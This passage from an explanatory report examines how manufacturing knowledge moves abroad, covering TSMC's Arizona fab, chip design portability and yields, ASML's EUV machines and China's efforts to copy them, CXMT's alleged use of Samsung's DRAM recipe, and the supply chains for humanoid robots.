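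TSMC planned to start production at its Arizona factory in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers (Fortune, 2023). But chief executive C.C. Wei later told investors that volume production had begun in the last quarter of 2024, with yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips*.

The head of TSMC's Arizona business said in October 2024 that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post, gives a reported yield of around 92%, still a few points above Taiwan's. Patel and colleagues explain why the early figure overstates Arizona's performance. TSMC had been making these chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so it had already found the best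 settings. Arizona also began with small chips, which are less likely to contain a flaw than the large AI chips that Taiwan was making. Even so, a new site with many recent recruits reached a competitive yield almost at once, which suggests that process knowledge can be transferred.

TSMC had more trouble matching Taiwan's costs. The Arizona business lost roughly $1.25 billion before it became profitable in 2025, and Borecraft cites the head of AMD, a TSMC customer, as saying that the chips cost 5–20% more than those from Taiwan. Costs were higher partly because most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials hadn't opened plants in Arizona by late 2025. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it left this to a supplier, Linde. An outage at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the factory and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The site's quarterly profit fell from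 $140 million to $1.4 million.

TSMC's Arizona site earned more than NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3% of the company's revenue. Some of its AI chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects a bare chip to the rest of a computer, according to *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). The site also still depended on Taiwanese staff. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported in May that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year assignments there. If yields hold up after they leave, that would be the best evidence so far that the Americans have learned the process. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona factory on December 4, 2026, and aims to make more advanced chips at its second from late 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

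A company that wants to move its process knowledge overseas can therefore do so in under four years, including the time to build the factory. This can benefit the leader as much as the manufacturer. The United States, for example, is gaining a process it lacked because a Taiwanese company agreed to bring it. But TSMC trained the recruits, sent the engineers, hired its usual Taiwanese builders and copied its own control systems. A rival that steals the files gets none of that help. It can try to hire some of the people, as Suntech did for solar panels, but Suntech needed only a handful of specialists, while TSMC needed more than a thousand engineers on site even after two decades of learning from its first American factory.

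### When design and production can be separated

Gary Pisano and Willy Shih, of Harvard Business School, proposed a way to judge which products a company can design in one place and make in another. Their two criteria in *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* (2012) are how modular the product is and how mature its manufacturing process is. A product is modular if designers can write down what the factory needs to know, and can change the design without worrying about how the factory works. A process is mature if it is stable and offers few chances for large improvements. The table has one of their examples in each cell.

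| | Mature process | Process still changing quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **High modularity** | Desktop computers | Advanced chips |
| **Low modularity** | Heat-treated metal parts | Protein drugs made in living cells |

A computer company can choose a different memory module without asking how the factory fits it, so design and assembly can be on different continents. Advanced chip factories give designers a set of rules, and designers who follow them can mostly ignore how the factory carries out each step, even though the steps change with every generation. Heat treatment is an old process, but it alters a part's hardness and can distort its shape, so a designer who doesn't know the furnace may specify a gear that comes out too soft or warped. Design and production are hardest to separate for protein drugs, because a change in how a company grows the cells can change the drug itself, and the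 methods are still developing. Pisano and Shih advise companies to keep research and production close together in such cases.

The TEA laser probably resembled the protein drugs, since whether it worked depended on the layout of its parts and nobody had settled on a way to build it. When Chinese companies began assembling solar panels, the process was already mature enough that they could buy a complete production line.

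This test doesn't quite measure how easily a design can move to another factory, because it assumes that the designer and the factory cooperate. Nvidia can do without its own factory because TSMC works closely with it, but Nvidia designs its chips for TSMC's process. A rival factory that obtained the files would have a design made for TSMC's design rules, which could still be hard to manufacture there.

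The leader also has some choice over where its products fall in the table. If its AI changed the production process every few months, more of its products would stay in the right-hand column, and a stolen design might be for a process that the leader had already replaced. Designing parts around its own machines would move its products to the bottom row. But a leader that wants to earn money from factories in Germany or Japan has an incentive to design robots that ordinary machines can make, and those designs would be the easiest to copy.

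Most complex products have parts in several cells. Many factories could make the warehouse robot's frame and wiring from the files. Its gears depend on heat treatment, and its processor depends on a process that very few companies have. A manufacturer that can't make those parts can still build the robot if it can buy them, and it may already have better gear-makers than the leader does.

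## Chips: designs tied to a process and to scarce machines

The processor is probably the hardest part of the warehouse robot to make from stolen files. Engineers design chips entirely on computers, so a thief could in principle take the whole design. But many of the files suit only one factory's process, and the most advanced processes need a machine that only one company in the world makes.

### From a specification to a wafer

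A chip begins as a specification of what it should do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into hardware code, which looks like a computer program but describes circuits. Software translates the code into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software then places each gate and routes each wire. The result is a layout file giving the exact shape of everything on every layer of the chip.

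A specialist workshop makes masks from the layout, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. In the factory, a lithography machine uses light to print each mask's pattern onto a wafer coated with *photoresist*, a chemical that changes where light hits it. Other machines then etch material away, add thin films or alter the silicon underneath. Repeating this cycle layer by layer typically takes about three months for an advanced chip.

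The layout has to follow the rules of one process. A *foundry*, which makes chips to other companies' designs, gives its customers a *process design kit* containing many rules, such as the smallest gap allowed between two wires, and models that predict how quickly each type of transistor switches and how much current leaks through it. The foundry gets these numbers by making and measuring test chips. Designers also need a library of standard cells, which are ready-drawn gates that fit together like tiles. Pisano and Shih could count advanced chips as modular because of these kits.

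Suppose SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest foundry, obtained a layout that Nvidia's engineers had drawn for TSMC. Some wires would be too close together for SMIC to print. SMIC's transistors would switch at different speeds from TSMC's, so some signals would arrive too late. SMIC couldn't fix this by enlarging the whole drawing, because some dimensions would have to grow more than others. Its engineers would need to make a new layout from an earlier file, using their own design kit.

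| File or object | Can another factory use it? |
|---|---|
| Specification | Yes |
| Hardware code | Mostly, though some blocks depend on one factory's circuits |
| Netlist | Not directly, since it lists gates from one library, but software can translate it |
| Layout | No, engineers have to produce and check a new one |
| Masks | No, they carry the old layout |
| Process recipe | Only with very similar machines, and usually after much adjustment |

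The hardware code is therefore worth more to a rival than the later files. A thief with only the layout could work out the gates and connections, but would lack the names and comments that explain what each part is for. Analogue circuits, such as those that exchange data with memory chips, are harder to move between processes because engineers tune them to the electrical behaviour of one.

Apple did this rework for the A9, its 2015 phone processor, because it wanted both Samsung and TSMC to make the chip. Samsung's version measured about 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 104.5, and phones with either version performed almost identically. But Apple had design kits and engineering help from both foundries, while a thief would have help from at most one.

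Two processes with the same name can also differ. The industry labels processes by "node", a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) that once described the smallest features and is now only a rough guide. The OECD's *The chip landscape* gives the example of a company that wants a second factory for a power-management chip it designed for a 40-nanometre process. Another foundry's 40-nanometre process would be of little use if that foundry had optimised it for radio chips. The OECD adds that designs increasingly depend on a foundry's packaging too, which makes them even harder to move.

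### Whether AI makes the rework cheap

AI already does parts of chip design well. In 2021 Google published a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip within hours, and has used it for several generations of its AI processors. Outside researchers disputed whether it beat existing software, and Google replied that the researchers hadn't trained it properly. In 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in one of these processors. In 2026 the startup Verkor reported that its AI agent had taken a simple processor from a 219-word specification to a finished layout in 12 hours.

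Nobody can manufacture Verkor's layout as it stands. The agent used ASAP7, a kit that academics wrote to imitate a 7-nanometre process, and no factory runs the process it describes.

Nvidia's experience is closer to the task a rival would face. About ten people used to spend most of a year redrawing Nvidia's library of standard cells each time the company adopted a new process. In 2022 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that a program running on a couple of graphics processors could do 92% of the cells in a few days, and people did the rest. The task suits AI because software can check immediately whether a cell breaks a design rule. A rival with capable AI could probably save much of the engineering time needed to move a whole design to another process, provided it also had the necessary design software. The United States has at times restricted the sale of that software to China.

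AI helps less with the rest of the cost, because it can only design to the design kit it has, and a factory new to a process will have poor models. A layout may then pass every check and still fail on the wafer. Testing it takes a new set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and another few months of production.

Reworking a design also doesn't improve the rival's process. If SMIC fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre than TSMC, the same design takes up more silicon. The largest AI processors already measure about 8 square centimetres, and a standard lithography machine can't print a chip much larger than 8.5. SMIC would have to divide such a design into several chips or leave parts of it out.

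### How defects multiply the cost of a large chip

Two factories can make the same chip equally well on paper and still get very different yields. Dust and small faults in the process leave defects scattered over each wafer. If there are *D* defects per square centimetre on average, a chip with an area of *A* square centimetres has *A* × *D* defects on average. When defects fall at random, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a chip has none:

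*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

In a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an AI processor of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of the chips work. In a factory with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the average is 2.4 and only about 9% work. A standard wafer holds roughly 65 chips of this size, so the first factory gets about 29 working chips from each wafer and the second gets about 6.

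| Chip | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor, 8 cm² | 45% | 9% |
| Robot's main processor, 1 cm² | 90% | 74% |
| Motor controller, 0.1 cm² | 99% | 97% |

The less experienced factory loses almost nothing on the motor controller. It could also split the AI processor into eight small chips, discard the bad ones and connect the rest, which would raise the usable share of its silicon from 9% to 74%. But it would then need advanced packaging, and the connections between chips use space and power.

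The formula underestimates the yield of large chips, since defects tend to cluster and several often land on the same chip. Companies also sell chips with a faulty section switched off. The real difference between these two factories would therefore probably be less than fivefold. The factory with the lower yield could compensate by processing more wafers if it had enough lithography machines.

### The machine that only ASML sells

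Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, so engineers call them immersion machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, after what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a 30-year race. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one to China, and export controls have kept ASML from selling any there since.

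Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which is some 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. Air and glass would absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum and is directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The mask, which carries the chip's pattern, is also a mirror. More mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, it could deviate from its intended shape by only a tenth of a millimetre.

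Gilli, Gilli and colleagues argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that the main difficulty is keeping each of these parts working while the others produce heat, vibration and contamination. The mask, for example, mustn't shake the mirrors, though it accelerates as hard as a car that reaches 100 kilometres an hour in a fraction of a second. A machine has over 100,000 components, or about 700,000 if the parts inside them are counted separately. About 5,000 suppliers provide them, including Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers, and ASML has spent decades working out with them which combinations work. ASML charges around $180 million for a machine, and about $380 million for the newest type.

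A rival that copied the machine perfectly would still need other things to run it:

- photoresist, which comes mostly from a few Japanese companies
- equipment to apply and develop the photoresist, a market that Tokyo Electron has almost entirely to itself
- blank masks, which two or three companies make
- machines that inspect masks with EUV light, where the Japanese company Lasertec has close to a monopoly

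Suppliers adjust these products to the machine and to each other, so a Chinese replacement for one could upset the rest. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine alone. One engineer reportedly prevented a breakdown by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

### China's prototype and the machine that may not exist

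China has nevertheless built an EUV prototype, with help from former ASML employees. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished it early that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, more than 3,000 researchers work on the wider programme, which Huawei coordinates. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer.

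*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) draws on the same Reuters investigation. The builders took some components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and earned bonuses for reassembling them successfully. Sources in the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without the former ASML staff.

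One of those former employees, Lin Nan, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and leads a team developing a light source. The source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A second team, in Harbin, has used a different method to reach about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's machines.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. ASML called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation", as Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. By late July nobody had published evidence for the suspicion. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported that some people in the industry ridiculed it because a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels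 in large cargo planes. ASML said it had shipped no EUV machine to China, nor any component specifically designed for one. Parts could still have reached China through someone else, as the prototype's builders had apparently arranged on a smaller scale.

A smuggled machine would show Chinese engineers how its parts are arranged and help them copy some of the parts. Gilli and colleagues think it would teach them much less about making the parts work together, since most of that knowledge is tacit and no single person has all of it. Placing the capacitor on Collins's laser was a simple version of the same problem, but anyone could see the right position by visiting a working laser. Visiting one factory wouldn't be enough to learn how thousands of suppliers make their parts.

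In the autumn, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented another Chinese prototype light source, said that 90% of its components came from China, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the prototype performed far below what a factory needs. Experts told Jo they doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that export controls were pointless.

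### When China might have its own EUV machines

Estimates range from 2028 to about 2040, largely because people are predicting different events.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | The prototype produces chips | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources in the project | The prototype produces chips | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Machines that work but aren't ready for commercial use | By 2030 |
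| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Low and colleagues | Machines in large-scale commercial production | 2037–2039, before adjustments |

ASML shipped its first EUV machines to research centres in 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019. So Patel's prediction for 2030 and a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s could both be right.

Low and colleagues, writing for the research group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, based their dates on ASML's history. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from a comparable prototype to commercial production, and they added this to 2025. They used the same approach for Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and arrived at the mid-2030s. They acknowledge that one company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, so they also considered why China might be faster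 or slower.

Several things should speed China up. It knows which approach worked, so it doesn't have to repeat the experiments with xenon that ASML ran before settling on tin. It can hack ASML and hire more of its staff. Its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML's suppliers, by contrast, had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in a machine and may eventually replace some physical tests with simulations. Low and his co-authors consider AI's effect one of the largest uncertainties in their forecast.

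Chinese optics and materials companies have much less experience than Zeiss or the Japanese suppliers had when EUV development began. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the domestic market for photoresists used with DUV machines, and have barely started on those for EUV. A new lithography machine also needs a chipmaker willing to run wafers through it and report what goes wrong. TSMC, Intel and Samsung did this for ASML and also invested in the company. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines wherever they can get them, though export controls are changing that.

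Gilli and colleagues are more doubtful that China can catch up in a useful time. They point out that it still hasn't matched ASML's immersion DUV machines from the late 2000s, and that ASML already sells a new generation of EUV machines. This is good evidence against mass production in the next few years, but weaker evidence against it in the late 2030s, because ASML's suppliers also learned by trial and error, and China has started with people who saw the result. A different light source could also help China catch up. Tsinghua University is in the early stages of developing one that uses a particle accelerator.

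### Advanced chips from older machines

SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing several patterns on top of each other with immersion DUV machines. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips the same way in 2018. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and SMIC has reportedly upgraded some of its older ones with refurbished parts, according to TechSpot. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor is made with a newer SMIC process that also uses ASML's DUV machines.

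Each extra pattern takes machine time and has to line up with the last one, so the factory produces fewer wafers and more of its chips fail. Gilli and colleagues consider the method inefficient, hard to scale up and less and less competitive from 5 nanometres down. But the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Huawei will be able to print "huge quantities" of cutting-edge chips with older machines unless the United States and its allies restrict sales and servicing of those machines. However, it also puts Huawei's current production at a fraction of what American companies and their allies make. Both could be right about the technology, since a government that wants AI chips badly enough can pay for a low yield. How many chips it gets then depends on how many DUV machines it has.

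China has also started to make immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai would build about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with several, but nobody has published how fast or accurately it works. According to Tom's Hardware, it still needs critical parts from Japan, and delays in getting them limited production in 2026. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who warned that it is very difficult to keep such a machine running around the clock for a year.

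Chinese companies have done much better with other chipmaking machines. Domestic suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films, but 18% for lithography machines, mostly ones used for less advanced work.

### The Samsung recipe and CXMT

Memory chips provide the best evidence that a rival can catch up by using stolen process knowledge. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a company in Hefei, China, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It began in 2016. That same year, Samsung became the first company to develop an 18-nanometre DRAM process, at a cost of 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion). South Korean prosecutors say that CXMT built its business on that process.

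CXMT allegedly took the recipe for making a chip rather than the chip's layout. Samsung's process recipe plan specified which machines to use, in what order and with what settings. 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, reports that a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park copied information from the plan by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016. CXMT's first attempt at a recipe had been poor. After Park joined, the company quickly completed one with 615 steps, whose order hardly changed afterwards. Park is now hiding in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

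Other Samsung staff came too, for at least twice their previous salary after tax. Prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan, Project Hefei, to obtain the recipe by September 2016, recruit key engineers by October and produce 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* describes the plan based on leaked court documents.

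South Korean courts have convicted several people over leaked chip secrets. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim, a former Samsung manager who had run development at CXMT, to six years and four months in prison. It found that he had illegally acquired Samsung's secrets and used them in China, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. This was a retrial, because the Supreme Court had ruled that lower courts should treat acquiring, using and passing on a secret as separate crimes. The same week, another court sentenced a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon to seven years for conspiring in the leak and knowingly using the stolen technology.

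Jeon denied this at his trial but admitted it on appeal in September. He said he was "100%" sure that the recipe was Samsung's, because in 2018 CXMT had ordered all the machines for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. He argued that no company would take that risk without a recipe that was certain to work. This evidence is indirect, and Jeon, who planned equipment purchases, hopes for a shorter sentence. Most of his co-defendants say they didn't know of any theft, and that the Korean engineers had reconstructed the process from their own experience and memory. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports a comparison that is hard to reconcile with their account, which found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's.

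CXMT also had a legal source of technology. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its memory cell to Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, said it had obtained 2.8 terabytes of its documents, and hired one of its senior engineers, Karl-Heinz Kuesters. He could tell his new colleagues which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to get a laboratory design into production. Wang, Xie and Patel think people like him mattered more in the long run than the documents.

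Twelve pages of notes seem to have been very useful to CXMT, which had the right engineers to interpret them. It could also still buy foreign machines, and 18-nanometre memory doesn't need EUV. Even with these advantages, CXMT didn't reach volume production of 18-nanometre memory until 2023, a copying lag of about seven years.

CXMT is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker. fnnews (2026) puts its market share in late 2025 at about 5%, while Wang and colleagues estimate that it shipped 9% of the world's DRAM that year, measured in bits. The lower figure is probably a share of revenue, since Wang and colleagues' sales figures for the four largest companies also give CXMT about 5%. CXMT's memory is used in more than 30% of the non-Huawei Android phones sold in China, according to a supply-chain source in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

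CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, about $1 billion, after nearly a decade of losses that the city of Hefei helped to cover. Its operating margin reached 70% in the first quarter of 2026, after a worldwide shortage pushed up memory prices, even though its cost per bit for the current generation of memory was still more than 30% above its competitors'. At the end of 2025 it used only about 2% of its capacity to make the stacked memory that AI processors need, although Wang and his co-authors expect that share to grow quickly.

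### Where the chip factories are

China is a large chipmaker by volume. SEMI, the industry's trade association, predicted in 2024 that Chinese factories would have almost a third of the world's chipmaking capacity by 2025, about the same as China's share of all manufacturing. The OECD warns that commercial databases probably miss some Chinese capacity, because companies there have little reason to publicise it while other governments complain about oversupply.

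Most of this capacity is for older processes. Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea had 31%, with practically none in the United States or China. SMIC has since expanded its 7-nanometre production, and TSMC has brought more advanced processes to Arizona, but TSMC still makes its most advanced chips, now at 2 nanometres, in Taiwan.

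Capacity figures are also a poor guide to output, because they count wafers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 17% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2027 but to ship only 12% of the bits, since its process fits less memory onto each wafer. The gap could be greater for large AI processors, because the yield is lower too.

The leader's best chip designs therefore already go to factories abroad, but in Taiwan rather than China. China would gain much more from AI-generated designs for the small chips that control a robot's motors, sensors and battery. It has plenty of factories for these chips, which don't need EUV, and a few extra defects per wafer would hardly affect their cost.

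## Robots: mechanical parts, suppliers and control software

A humanoid robot has arms, legs and usually hands, so it can work in places designed for people. Actuators, the units that move its joints, make up 40–60% of the cost of its parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. An actuator combines a motor, gears or a screw, a position sensor and the electronics that drive the motor. Other sensors and cameras account for 10–20% of the cost, the computer for 10–15%, and the frame and battery for 5–10% each. A buyer can take all of these apart. The control software is much easier to hide, so a leader that sold its robots abroad might hope to keep its advantage in software.

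### What a buyer learns by dismantling a robot

McKinsey names makers for most of the parts in this table.

| Part | What dismantling it shows | Who makes it | The hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Nearly everything | Many companies, including suppliers to electric-car makers | Fitting enough power into a small joint |
| Magnets | Size and composition | Mostly Chinese companies | Refining the rare earths and processing the alloy |
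| Gear reducers | Tooth shapes and type of steel | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | Precision manufacture |
| Roller screws | Thread shapes and type of steel | SKF (Sweden) and a few Asian specialists | Precision manufacture |
| Force and touch sensors | Layout, but not how the maker calibrated them | ATI (US) and OnRobot (Denmark) for force, start-ups for touch | Calibration for force, design for touch |
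| Batteries | Chemistry and cell layout | CATL (China), LG and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Making cells in volume, though anyone can buy them |
| Computer | Which chips it uses | Mostly Nvidia, while Tesla has its own | Making the chip, and getting all the electronics to work together safely |
| Learned control software | Little, if the owner encrypts it | Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AgiBot and others | Design, including the training data |

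The gear reducer is one part that is easy to measure but hard to make. A motor spins too fast and too weakly to bend a robot's knee, so the reducer slows the rotation and increases its force. Many humanoids use a strain-wave gear, in which a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside sits inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup against the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor.

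Anyone who opens the gear can count its teeth, but a copy might work perfectly on the first day and fail months later. The cup flexes twice on every turn of the motor, or 360 million times in 1,000 hours at 3,000 turns a minute, so a small flaw in the steel or its heat treatment can grow into a crack. Makers need special tools and measuring equipment, and customers test new suppliers for a long time. McKinsey therefore expects the supply of these gears to grow more slowly than it would for electronics.

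Roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example to straighten a leg. Several threaded rollers surround a threaded shaft and share the load. If the threads don't match very closely, a few rollers carry most of the load and wear out early.

Hands are difficult to design and to make. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. In October 2026 a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said that custom gears still raised reliability concerns (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company still had to make sure the robot wouldn't wear out after a month. Someone who stole the Optimus files today would get a design that Tesla can't yet make reliably.

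By Pisano and Shih's test, a humanoid is closer to a protein drug than to a desktop computer. Nobody sells a standard plug-in actuator, so most robot companies develop their own and adjust the rest of the robot to it. That should make a design harder to move to another factory. Designs for robot bodies will probably become easier to move as the industry settles on standard parts.

Unitree, a large robot manufacturer based in Hangzhou, had only 262 patents in January 2026, including 20 Chinese invention patents, because it preferred to keep its technology secret. It warned investors in its share prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), that it might therefore be unable to stop others from copying its robots. This is weak evidence that copying is easy, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

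### Building a robot without Chinese parts

The parts for an older version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) takes this estimate from an analysis that McKinsey cited. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investment newsletter, attributes almost the same figures to Morgan Stanley, so both sources are probably using the same estimate. The gap is smaller for simpler machines. An industrial robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*.

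These ratios reflect today's small orders. McKinsey points out that suppliers have little reason to build production lines for humanoid parts while so few companies buy them, and that costs outside China might fall a lot if suppliers built such lines. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* nevertheless forecasts that by 2050 a humanoid will cost about $50,000 in rich countries and as little as $15,000 in poorer countries that use Chinese suppliers. That forecast would be unreliable if AI transforms manufacturing before then.

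Even a threefold difference in cost might be affordable. If avoiding Chinese parts added $85,000 to the cost of each robot, a million robots a year would cost the leader an extra $85 billion. That is about 3% of the value American factories add in a year, and a country with much better AI could probably pay it.

Getting enough parts at any price could be harder. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* estimates that China has 40% of the world's capacity for the precision bearings and position sensors that humanoids use, and 30% for the circuit boards that drive the motors. Other countries could make more of these. China's share for magnets is 90%, and a Chinese block on exports disrupted Optimus production in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*.

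### What China still imports

Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers for some of the most precise parts. Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for exact positioning, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. China is strong in actuators that rotate a joint but behind in planetary roller screws, according to OODA Loop's *Where China Leads and Lags in Humanoid Joint Architecture*. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software, Hardware* says American companies lead in fingertip touch sensors, although several Chinese companies now make advanced ones.

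Unitree buys about 20% of its materials, by value, from abroad. SemiAnalysis wrote that Unitree's G1 humanoid no longer contained any American components, but MERICS lists Unitree among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer. Both can be right, because Unitree sells a basic G1 without an Nvidia computer and a research version that can include one.

China will probably replace many of these imports. TrendForce's *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry* (2026) predicts that the electric-car supply chain will provide substitutes for foreign motion and power parts, though parts small enough for a humanoid are harder to make than car parts. If the leader wanted to withhold precision parts in the meantime, it would need its allies' help. A Chinese ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A for key robot components such as motors, reducers and screws, China and Europe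 a B, and the United States a C.

### How many humanoids each country builds

China built 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world's total, according to MERICS. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. The counts may differ partly because some include robots on wheels.

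The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots, with China accounting for 77.9%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a much higher share. IDC's percentage seems to refer to robots sold in China, while TechNode's refers to robots from Chinese companies.

| Company | Output | Price or cost |
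|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Over 5,500 shipped in 2025, about 18,000 built in total by August 2026 | About €11,650 for the G1 |
| AgiBot (Shanghai) | 8,600–9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026, 20,000 built in total by September | At most about $35,000 on average, judging by revenue |
| Tesla | A few dozen a week in spring 2026, several hundred a week in August | Over $60,000 to build, not yet on sale |

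Unitree's total comes from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), and AgiBot's total and revenue come from Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Tesla's estimated costs are from Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market*, which attributes nearly a fifth of parts costs to the hands.

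These robots aren't equivalent. The G1 is about as tall as a child, and Unitree sells many of its robots to universities and for entertainment. A full-size Atlas from Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai owns, costs at least €120,000. Unitree's average price of about 174,000 yuan ($24,000) is a better guide to its business than the G1's price. That average is the revenue in its prospectus divided by the 5,632 humanoids it sold between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unlike the solar companies, Unitree has been profitable, with a gross margin of 60% in 2025.

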